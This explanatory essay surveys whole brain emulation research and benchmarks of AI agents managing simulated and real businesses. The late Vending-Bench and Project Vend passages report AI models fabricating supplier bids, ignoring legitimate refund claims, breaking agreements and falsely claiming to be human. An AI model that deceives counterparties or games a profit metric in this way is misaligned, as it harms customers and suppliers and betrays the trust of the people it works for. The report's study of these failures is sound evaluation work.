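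In an online discussion of the paper, Eth said the probes might contain ordinary electronics, be made from folded DNA or be unlike anything that exists today. A reader objected that nanotechnology is rarely the most practical way to study very small things, because biologists already do it with microscopes and genetic sequencing. The reply was that much of biotechnology counts as nanotechnology, since it has working parts smaller than 100 nanometres. That definition makes it easier to claim that emulation needs nanotechnology, but the claim becomes much less interesting because glowing proteins, which already exist, would qualify.

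Another reader suggested that surgeons attach an artificial extension to the brain instead of scanning it. The person's memories and abilities would gradually move into the extension as the original brain aged. Eth thought this would be much harder, because its designers would need to understand how the brain processes information and would probably still need nanotechnology to connect the extension to the brain.

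### Do physical limits rule it out?

Limits on information rule out some designs, even for a superintelligent designer. No channel can carry more data than Shannon's formula allows, so a brain full of tiny radio transmitters won't work. But a designer can use light, ultrasound or fibres instead of radio, or put more electrodes in the brain so that each has to separate signals from fewer neurons.

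The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1997 that "no law of physics" forbids a tool that could observe the brain from inside. Marblestone and colleagues quote him, and their calculations mostly support him. Chips near the practical limits of physics could process the minimum data from a human brain using about 15 millionths of a watt. That is hundreds of millions of times less than the radio-frequency chips would use, though this figure excludes the power needed to amplify and transmit the signals.

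The limit on data rates also matters much less for mapping a brain than for recording its activity. It takes 37 bits to identify one neuron out of 86 billion, so 100 bits might be enough to describe what a synapse connects to and how strong it is. Describing all the brain's synapses would then take about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ bits. The devices could send that much data in just over three days, even at a thousandth of the rate needed to record every neuron.

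So the known limits rule out some designs but not the whole idea. A laboratory would still have to make billions of cell-sized devices, get them into the right places and keep the patient alive, and no existing trend shows when anyone will be able to do that.

### Why a first emulation may not need nanotechnology

A preserved brain stays still and can't overheat or have a stroke. Technicians can cut it up, use microscopes the size of a room and take ten years to scan it. In 2005 Kurzweil acknowledged that it was already possible to scan a frozen brain, though not quickly enough to map all its connections. He still thought uploading would need robots inside the brain to capture enough detail. Nobody has built those robots, but researchers have since used electron and expansion microscopy to map synapses in preserved tissue.

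Eth objects that a dead brain shows only structure. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed filling in the rest with experiments on living neurons, using the results to improve the model and decide what to test next. Researchers can also record small samples of neurons in living animals, or in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, treats scanning a particular brain and working out how its parts function as largely independent problems. If that's right, researchers need enough recordings from other brains to learn how a neuron's structure determines what it does, but they don't have to record every neuron in the brain they want to copy.

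Better probes would make those recordings easier to collect, and could be essential if we can't learn enough from the brain's structure alone. Otherwise, the people who most need nanorobots are those who want their brains copied while they are still alive.

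## From a scan to a working emulation

To turn a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, into a working emulation, researchers would also have to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is, and how both change with experience. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this they can work out from the wiring. Sebastian Seung, who later helped to map the fly brain, debated the question with J. Anthony Movshon in 2012, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Seung thought a connectome could reveal how a brain perceives and remembers. Movshon replied that you could know every connection and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into behaviour.

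### What the wiring leaves out

Most simulations based on a connectome use a very simple model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires a spike when its voltage reaches a threshold. In simplified form, the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + w\sum_j A_{ij}\, s_j(t).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and $s_j(t)$ is the spikes arriving from neuron $j$. The constant $w$ converts synapses into voltage, $\tau$ sets how slowly the charge leaks away, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage. The wiring diagram gives only the size of $A_{ij}$. Fly researchers used software to predict the signs, and every other number has to come from experiments or guesswork.

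Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome doesn't give the exact strength or delay of a synapse, or the concentrations of the dozens of ion channels that shape a neuron's response. Current fly maps also leave out electrical synapses, so signals may travel along routes the maps don't show.

Even so, researchers can learn a good deal from wiring. Srinivas Turaga's team at Janelia built 50 models of the fly's visual system from a connectome and trained them to detect motion. The simulated neurons' activity almost entirely matched recordings from 26 studies of living flies. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded many types of visual neuron and found that cells with similar connections didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations based on wiring give a "sketch" of what a brain area does and are unreliable for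 individual cell types.

Randi and colleagues tested this more directly in the worm. They switched on single neurons with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. Signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

### Signalling and learning

The equation above is also limited because it keeps $A_{ij}$ fixed, whereas a brain changes its connections as it runs, through processes that take anywhere from a fraction of a second to weeks.

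| Process | Timescale | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond to inputs and fire | Milliseconds to seconds | Well-tested equations |
| Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken | Up to several seconds | Included in some detailed simulations |
| Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Minutes to hours | Fit laboratory experiments, but may not hold in natural conditions |
| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | Poorly understood |

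An emulation with only the first two processes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but probably not longer. The slower processes, the update rules, depend on chemistry inside the neuron, including which genes are active and which proteins it makes.

Destructive scanning can't show how experience changes a synapse, because researchers would need to measure the same synapse before and after, and the first scan destroys it. Comparing two brains scanned at different times doesn't solve the problem, because their synapses were different to begin with. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

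Small errors in the update rules could matter a lot. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and antidepressants can alter emotional responses, though neither initially changes the brain's wiring. By contrast, people can lose a large amount of brain tissue and still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore talk sensibly at first and then drift away from the original.

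Researchers could try to learn the rules from a huge number of small experiments. In each one, they would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a particular way, preserve it after a set time and measure its molecules. A million of these measurements might cost about $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Simulating the chemistry instead is much more expensive for now. Bartol and colleagues (2025) needed about 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate ten seconds of one signalling process in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse.

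However, researchers might not have to repeat this work for every brain. If people differ mostly in their wiring, the same rules could apply, with some adjustments, to everybody's emulation.

### Forty years of the worm

White and colleagues published the roundworm's wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work, but nobody has yet made a convincing emulation of the animal. The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011 as an open project to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its behaviour. Its contributors had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate others using data from different species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the nervous system to the body and not back.

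BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, closes that loop. It has detailed models of 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons and a soft body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled that of real worms. The virtual worm senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. But it can't learn, and like every other worm simulation, it leaves out the signalling molecules called neuropeptides. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them.

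Recording the worm's neurons as it moves is hard, so modellers have had little data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for about 15 to 20 seconds. In the type of network that improved most steadily with more data, each doubling of the data divided the error by 1.57. If that trend held, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

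Attempts to emulate the worm have had discouraging results, but a mammal could be easier in some ways. Few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals that bypass synapses. A wiring diagram may therefore explain less about a worm than about a mouse.

### The 2024 fruit-fly model

Attempts to simulate the fly's brain have been more successful. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used the map of that brain to simulate all its roughly 140,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same threshold, delay and other properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

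In a computer model of the fly brain, activating the neurons that taste sugar also activated neurons that help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Silencing those neurons in living flies stopped them from extending it, so the model had identified the right cells. It also identified circuits involved in grooming the antennae. Because the model treats all neurons as identical, these results are good evidence that wiring alone can explain some reflexes.

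Feeding and grooming are simple responses, though. Schons notes that most of the simulated brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure can't apply to fly behaviour in general, because the researchers studied so little of it.

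*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) argues that a real insect emulation would need detailed models of how each neuron's branches process signals. Collins thought one could be ready within 20 years. The Berkeley model suggests that reflexes need less detail, but it doesn't show how much learning or navigation would require.

### The virtual fly of 2026

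In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself and then ate. A display next to the fly showed flickering neurons. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team connected the Berkeley brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Dust or sugar in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves, and the cycle starts again.

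In Eon's simulation, the brain model only selects a movement. The body's controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the six legs. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and the simulation had none of them. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. It also described the model's visual activity as somewhat "decorative", because that activity had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

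Critics said the video could prove little. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body with built-in walking can turn even random signals into plausible steps. The foundation wants researchers to test an emulation by comparing its internal activity with a real brain's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

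An experiment published that August supports the critics. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The combination walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs. Only the artificial network learned, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain. The experiment didn't directly test Eon's fly, which used hand-chosen links rather than a trained decoder, but it shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence that a brain has been emulated faithfully.

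Andregg replied that uploading has different levels. But by that standard, the Berkeley model was already a partial upload two years earlier. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon Systems, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, shared Hayworth's comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Eon says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure is enough to reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

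The obvious next step is to replace the ready-made controllers with the fly's own nerve cord. The new map of a male fly includes the cord, and hobbyists had connected the map to video games and robots within weeks of its release. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement. One simulated fly that appeared to play the game Beat Saber had been trained on a single song and made little use of its visual input.

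### A human-sized simulation

Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so the five minutes of brain activity they simulated would have taken ten hours to run.

The simulation was a test of computing, not an emulation of anyone. The neurons were simplified, and the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, which Schons says is five to ten times too few, though some estimates imply a real average of only about 2,000. The simulation ran slowly mainly because the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another.

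The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on the neuron model. Zanichelli and colleagues compare "point" neurons, which have no internal structure, with neurons divided into five compartments that can each have a different voltage. The table scales up their figures for a single neuron.

| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, each neuron | 0.3 million | 4 million |
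| Memory, each neuron | 15 kilobytes | 30 kilobytes |
| Mouse brain, 70 million neurons | $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, 1 terabyte | $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, 2 terabytes |
| Human brain, 86 billion neurons | $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, 1.3 petabytes | $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, 2.6 petabytes |

The operation counts appear to cover only the neurons. Updating the synapses takes far more operations, which probably explains why Schons's figure for the mouse is tens of times higher.

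### What one emulation would cost to run

A rough calculation from 2026 starts with the more detailed model. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and updating each one 10,000 times a second takes 80,000 operations a second. Adding the neurons gives

$$(1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 8 \times 10^{4}) + (8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 3.45 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations per second. Synapses account for 98% of the total. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second on this kind of work, so the job would take roughly 209,000 of them. Even that is optimistic, because a simulation that updates every synapse so often would spend most of its time moving data.

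But most of those updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so a program can leave a synapse alone until a spike reaches it, then calculate how the synapse would have changed in the meantime. This might make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and storing numbers less precisely would roughly double the speed again.

After these savings, memory becomes the limit.

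| Version of the simulation | Memory | H100s needed | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, without long-term learning | 2.7 petabytes | 209,000 | Arithmetic |
| With long-term learning added | 5 petabytes | about 450,000 | Arithmetic |
| Synapses updated only when spikes arrive, with less precise numbers | 3.5 petabytes | about 44,000 | Memory |
| Weakest synapses removed as well | 2 petabytes | about 25,000 | Memory |

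The calculation rounds the last figure to 20,000. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so one emulation running at natural speed would cost about $40,000 an hour. The plausible range is $20,000 to $80,000.

The estimate could easily be too low. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after losing its weakest synapses, and keeping them would roughly double the price. The engineers would also need to get more than 80 times as much simulated time out of each GPU as the Fudan team did, while running more complicated neurons with more synapses. Better chips and event-driven updates would provide part of that improvement, but perhaps not all of it, since communication between the GPUs was the main problem at Fudan.

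At $40,000 an hour, an emulation would cost 200 times as much as a skilled professional who earns $200 an hour. Running it five times faster on the same chips would cut the cost of an hour's work to $8,000. Running it much faster than that would be difficult, because the chips have to synchronise every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time.

Hardware will probably be cheaper by the time anyone has a human brain emulation to run. If computing became ten times cheaper every eight years, as it did in the decades before Hanson's forecast, the 200-fold gap would close in about 18 years. Developers could also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The network might imitate the next few seconds of behaviour well, but to copy how a person's beliefs change over years, developers might first have to run the original emulation for years.

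### Is data the bottleneck?

Schons argues that data, not hardware, is the main obstacle to emulation. He points out that a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has. Simulating a fly's neurons no longer takes special hardware either. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) runs a simple model of all 166,700 neurons in the male fly's nervous system on one consumer graphics card, at 1.46 times natural speed. If hardware were the main problem, we would already have good emulations of these animals.

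More recordings may not be enough, because many combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties can produce the same activity, and watching a brain doesn't show which one is right. Researchers also have to switch individual neurons on or off and see what changes. Ideally they would then map the wiring of the same animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets combining structure and activity from one individual are extremely rare.

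Hardware matters more for large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory and communication between chips to limit simulations of mammals. Researchers would also have to run a human model many times while correcting it. But a thousand one-hour trials at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, far less than the billions they would probably spend scanning the brain. Schons's claim therefore looks right about building the first accurate emulation, although hardware would have a much greater effect on whether anyone could afford to keep it running.

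Researchers need less data if a brain can tolerate more errors. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader noted that artificial neural networks often still work after engineers delete connections or add noise. The reader expected large brains to be at least as robust, with individual neurons mattering less than they do in a worm. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out but systematic ones don't, and gave the example of LSD, which in a tiny dose slightly changes signalling throughout the brain and has an enormous effect. The first reader thought researchers could catch systematic errors by checking the model against small groups of neurons in a dish.

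Both points are reasonable, but neither is conclusive for a human brain. Mineault notes that wiring explains much of what a fly's brain does, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A human emulation may therefore need more accurate synapse strengths than the fly models suggest.

Nobody expects to record all the neurons in a human brain soon, so researchers hope to predict what neurons do from their structure and molecules. They could develop this method in small animals, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply it to larger ones. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly could be ready in three to eight years. Those emulations would show whether the method works, but researchers would still have to test it on mammalian neurons.

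### Why the first human emulation would probably be generic

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. The original worm map combined data from five animals. For a human emulation, one group of volunteers might provide recordings, another might donate tissue for experiments on learning, and the wiring might come from someone else.

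A generic emulation built from a complete scan would still have a particular person's wiring, but its neurons would respond and learn according to averages. It might have some of the donor's habits or even memories. If individuality is stored mostly in the wiring, the emulation might be a rough copy of the donor, but the donor's personality could be largely missing if individuality depends on the exact strengths of synapses and the proteins inside them.

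A generic emulation is also easier to check than an emulation of a particular person. Researchers could test whether it sees, speaks and learns as people generally do. To show that an emulation had preserved a particular person, they would need detailed records of that person's memories and behaviour from before the scan, and they couldn't go back to the original brain for anything they had missed.

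## AI managers in simulated companies

Since 2024, several groups have tested AI models by putting them in charge of simulated companies. The models work as agents, which means that software gives them tools, such as a database or an email account, and lets them take a series of actions without a person's help. Nobody can yet test whether a human brain emulation could hold a job, because no such emulation exists.

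### What management tests, and what it leaves out

Most AI tests have a clear task and are scored soon afterwards, but managers rarely get a clear task or quick feedback. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that make their work hard. Managers never see everything that matters, so they have to estimate. The consequences of their decisions build up over years. Competitors respond, so a strategy that worked once may stop working. And managers have to satisfy several demands at once, such as winning and staying within a budget.

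This combination is useful for judging generality because one weakness can make a model fail despite its other strengths. A model that analyses sales data perfectly will still fail if it doesn't order stock. Hassabis also thinks today's models fall short of AGI on long tasks.

But management is only one kind of cognitive work, and simulations leave out much of it, such as winning the trust of real employees. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) simulate a software start-up in *CEO-BENCH*, but they represent its product only by a quality score because they found no reliable way to judge ideas for changing it. They also leave out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

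A good score doesn't require general intelligence, either. A short program with fixed rules made more money from that start-up than any AI model did. Four of the six people who tried Wang and colleagues' football game lost their jobs in it, so a bad score doesn't rule out general intelligence. Management tests are therefore more useful for finding particular weaknesses than for determining whether a system is AGI.

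### A car company in 2024

Between February and July 2024, 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a simulated car company. The game used real data on prices, car sales and economic disruption, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o did better than the human participants on market share and profit but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. Once those shocks came, it lost its job as chief executive sooner than they did.

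One of the four people who wrote up the experiment had founded the company that designed the game. GPT-4o is also long out of date. But later models have shown the same weakness, doing well while conditions are good and failing when conditions change.

### Managing a lender's finances

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built a simulator called EnterpriseArena. A language model acts as the finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month it can request information up to 20 times but can take only one action: close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Closing the books is the only way to get accurate accounts, but the model then can't try to raise money that month. New money takes one to six months to arrive.

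If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is

$$5R + C - 5{,}000N,$$

where $R$ is revenue over the last twelve months, $C$ is the remaining cash and $N$ is the number of information requests.

Han and colleagues report that simulated companies managed by eleven AI models survived in 16% of runs. Their figures for each model average 19%, or 16% without Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose companies survived in half its runs. Five models had no surviving companies. Most companies ran out of money, typically between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad.

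Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, survived. Their average score was $152 million, nearly twice the best model's $79 million. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up a large cash reserve before the downturn. Two experts with the same amounts of experience had earlier checked the simulator's accounts. If they were the same people, they already knew something about how it worked.

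The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was also one of the smallest. It survived 80% of its runs, while a version more than 40 times its size survived 20%. Luck could explain some of this, since each model had about five runs, but the models' behaviour also explains a good deal. Two of them failed in ways that don't look like a lack of financial knowledge. GPT-5.4 looked at the company's position at the start and then did nothing in 99% of months, and the larger Qwen model kept producing forecasts without ever closing the books.

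### Running a start-up for 500 days

Two groups published unrelated benchmarks called CEO-Bench in 2026. In Chen and colleagues' version, a model runs a fictional software company called NovaMind, which starts with $1 million and no customers. The model has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements and funding research. It can search the company's database but can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. Customers' tastes drift, competitors improve their products and the economy goes through cycles. The score is the company's cash on day 500, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

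Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with.

| Manager | Final cash, best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
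| Qwen 3.7 Max, the best of the rest | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

Judging models by their best runs makes erratic ones look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190, and an owner would get only one of the three outcomes. The fixed rules also had an advantage, because the researchers tried many versions in the simulator and kept the most profitable. The models could not compare strategies in advance, and neither could a human chief executive.

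The strongest models could do sophisticated analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 used past renewals and cancellations to estimate which customers would leave. Claude Fable 5 forecast its cash in the final weeks under several assumptions about lost customers. It also kept changing its strategy late into its best run, while Opus 4.8 became more passive once it had built up some cash.

Chen and colleagues estimate very loosely that a manager could make as much as $2.2 billion. Even a hundredth of that would be well above the best AI result.

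### A vending machine for a year

Running a vending machine is a much simpler business, but early models still had trouble with it. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found that the better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went wrong. In some runs, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. In others, it got stuck in "meltdown" loops that had little to do with the business, from which it rarely recovered. These failures didn't tend to occur when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have fixed them.

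The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It gives the model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, though this figure doesn't come from testing people. At the past rate, AI would take nearly five more years to reach it. That rate may not hold, since Astra's lead over Opus 5 alone equals about five months of gains at that rate.

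### Twenty years in charge of a football club

FM-Bench lasts much longer. A model runs a football club for 20 simulated years, choosing players, negotiating contracts, investing in facilities and setting line-ups. It faces about 340 to 400 decision points and can take any number of actions at each one. Nobody in the game can see a player's true ability, and scouts are consistently biased. A board can dismiss the manager, who can return up to three times, with a penalty.

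For a manager who finishes the 20 years and adds value to the club, the score is

$$18\ln\left(1+\frac{H}{60}\right) + 10\ln\left(1+\frac{V}{40}\right) + 6\ln\left(1+\frac{M}{80}\right).$$

$H$ is the number of points for honours, with 100 for winning the league. $V$ is the increase in the club's value and $M$ is the value of its squad, both in millions of the game's currency and adjusted for inflation.

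Claude Fable 5 came first among 15 models, averaging 90.9 over three versions of the game's world. For comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote an "oracle", a program that uses the same tools but can see the hidden information. It averaged 95.5.

The logarithms in the score compress large differences, so Fable 5 wasn't necessarily 95% as good a manager as the oracle. Winning 20 league titles instead of 10 adds only about 12 points. If the whole gap between Fable 5 and the oracle came from the club's increase in value, the oracle's club would have gained nearly 60% more than Fable 5's. The oracle itself isn't a perfect manager. Still, Fable 5 did very well without the hidden information, and every model far outscored a hand-written program that also lacked it and averaged 17. Unlike the start-up, the football club was hard to run with fixed rules.

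Fable 5 typically began renewing contracts 18 months before they expired, and it cut spending on facilities near the end, when the spending no longer had time to pay off. But all the models were poor at learning prices. A typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed, Fable 5 made 9, and the oracle needed only one. This fits Hassabis's complaint that models don't keep learning from experience. The set-up also made learning harder, because each decision point began a new conversation and the model's plans carried over only in a notebook it wrote itself.

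In the main test, the other clubs were ordinary computer opponents that didn't learn. Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models in one league, where they competed for the same players. Fable 5 still came first, but its score fell to 76.3, and ten different models won the title at least once. Kimi K2.6 dropped from second to ninth. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion unspent. The researchers ran this league only once, so the exact order may not be reliable.

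### Choosing between conflicting advice

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other CEO-Bench, in which the model must decide how much money to move between a company's business units. Four executives who want different things advise the model. For example, the finance chief wants to limit risk, while the marketing chief sees an opportunity that may soon pass. Each executive also has some private information.

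Five models, most of them fairly small, each worked through 13 scenarios once. They scored between 64 and 74 points overall. They were best at planning within the company's financial limits and worst at judging how bold to be. Some sided with a single adviser or ignored the company's earlier decisions.

These scores depend on the researchers' rules for a sensible plan, not on the company's later earnings. One model also played all four advisers and the chief executive, so it never faced independent disagreement. The two models that did worst on the easy scenarios scored about 86 on the ones meant to be hardest, but with so few scenarios, it's hard to tell whether that reflects skill or chance.

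*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment at INSEAD and Wharton, two business schools, in which human boards and a board of AI agents discussed the same business case. The AI agents followed normal board procedures. Evaluators rated the AI board well above the human boards for the quality of its decisions, its use of evidence, how fully its members took part and its plans for carrying out decisions. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. The AI board was weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

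Discussing a business case is much closer to what language models already do well than managing a company for years is. In a case discussion, the model has all the material at the start, and its work ends before the decision has any consequences.

### How the results compare

| Test | Task | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge experiment | Run a car company | Ahead on market share and profit, weak after shocks | 344 participants |
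| EnterpriseArena | Manage a lender's finances for 11 years | 16% of runs survived | Two professionals, who both survived |
| CEO-Bench (start-up) | Run a software company for 500 days | 3 of 16 models made money in their best run | None |
| CEO-Bench (advisers) | Divide money between business units | 64 to 74 points | None |
| FM-Bench | Run a football club for 20 years | Best model scored 90.9 | Six beginners, the best of whom scored 74.6 |
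| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a vending machine for a year | Best model made $15,515 | Estimate of $63,000 |
| INSEAD and Wharton | Discuss a business case | Ahead on most of the job, weaker on trust and empathy | Human boards |

AI did best at discussing a case, where it doesn't have to wait for results, and in the football game, which is long but gives the manager frequent, fairly complete reports. It did worst when it had to build up cash for a downturn it couldn't see coming. The tests used different models, though. Han and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between AI and finance professionals may have narrowed.

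The human comparisons also differ. None of the six people in the football study had played the game before. The best of them beat three of the 15 models after ten hours of play, and experienced players might do much better. DeepMind's "competent" grade of AGI requires matching the median skilled human, so beating beginners doesn't satisfy it. EnterpriseArena's comparison is the most relevant, but it includes only two people.

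Success in one simulation doesn't reliably carry over to another. Kimi K2.6 came second in the main football test but tenth in the start-up, where its best run ended with $44,000 of the original $1 million. Opus 4.8 came third in the start-up and twelfth in football. Fable 5 led both but wasn't among the top ten on Vending-Bench 2 in September. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that the company had already tested it by June. An AI with general management ability should do well in all three simulations. These results all predate Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2.

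### How rules, tools and prompts change the scores

A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) used another football game to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. With the same scaffold, switching between two DeepSeek models changed their scores as full managers by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Replacing a basic scaffold that had no memory with one of three others raised their scores by about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations.

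Two of those better scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, which companies sell for writing software. In the start-up, however, Fable 5 did worse with Claude Code than with Chen and colleagues' own simple scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with Codex. Both models also took fewer actions per simulated day with the commercial scaffolds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the scaffolds' instructions, written for software engineering, caused this. If so, some failures in these benchmarks may be fairly easy to fix without a better model.

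Giving a model more responsibility can also change its behaviour. In Zang's game, GPT-5.6 averaged 46.1 league points a season when it only picked the team and tactics, 58.1 when it could also buy players, and 46.8 when it had to sell players and manage budgets as well. With the full job, it took no action at 58% of its decision points, up from 1%. Three other models using the same scaffold had no comparable drop, so the scaffold can't be the whole explanation. Testing each skill separately would not have revealed the problem.

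The simulator's rules also affect the results. Chen and colleagues found that removing the start-up's competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their scoring counts only final cash, which rewards running the company down. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers even earlier, yet these runs earned second and third place. An owner who wanted the company to last would have ranked them differently. FM-Bench partly avoids this problem by averaging the club's value over the last three seasons and giving credit for the squad.

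Vending-Bench 2 has a similar problem with honesty, because Andon Labs instructs the model that only its bank balance will count. Claude Opus 5 made up bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In a version with competing AI managers, it also broke agreements with them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the earlier Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. The leaderboard therefore ranks the more honest manager lower, even though most employers would prefer it.

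Chen and colleagues add that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may offer a good deal in return for promises no real supplier would believe. Real customers and suppliers are harder to fool. The businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a real-money test, were losing money in December 2026.

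## AI managers in real businesses

Since 2025, AI models have also run several small businesses with real money. Most of the trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, and the first was a partnership with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Project Vend

Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom and put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them goods at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

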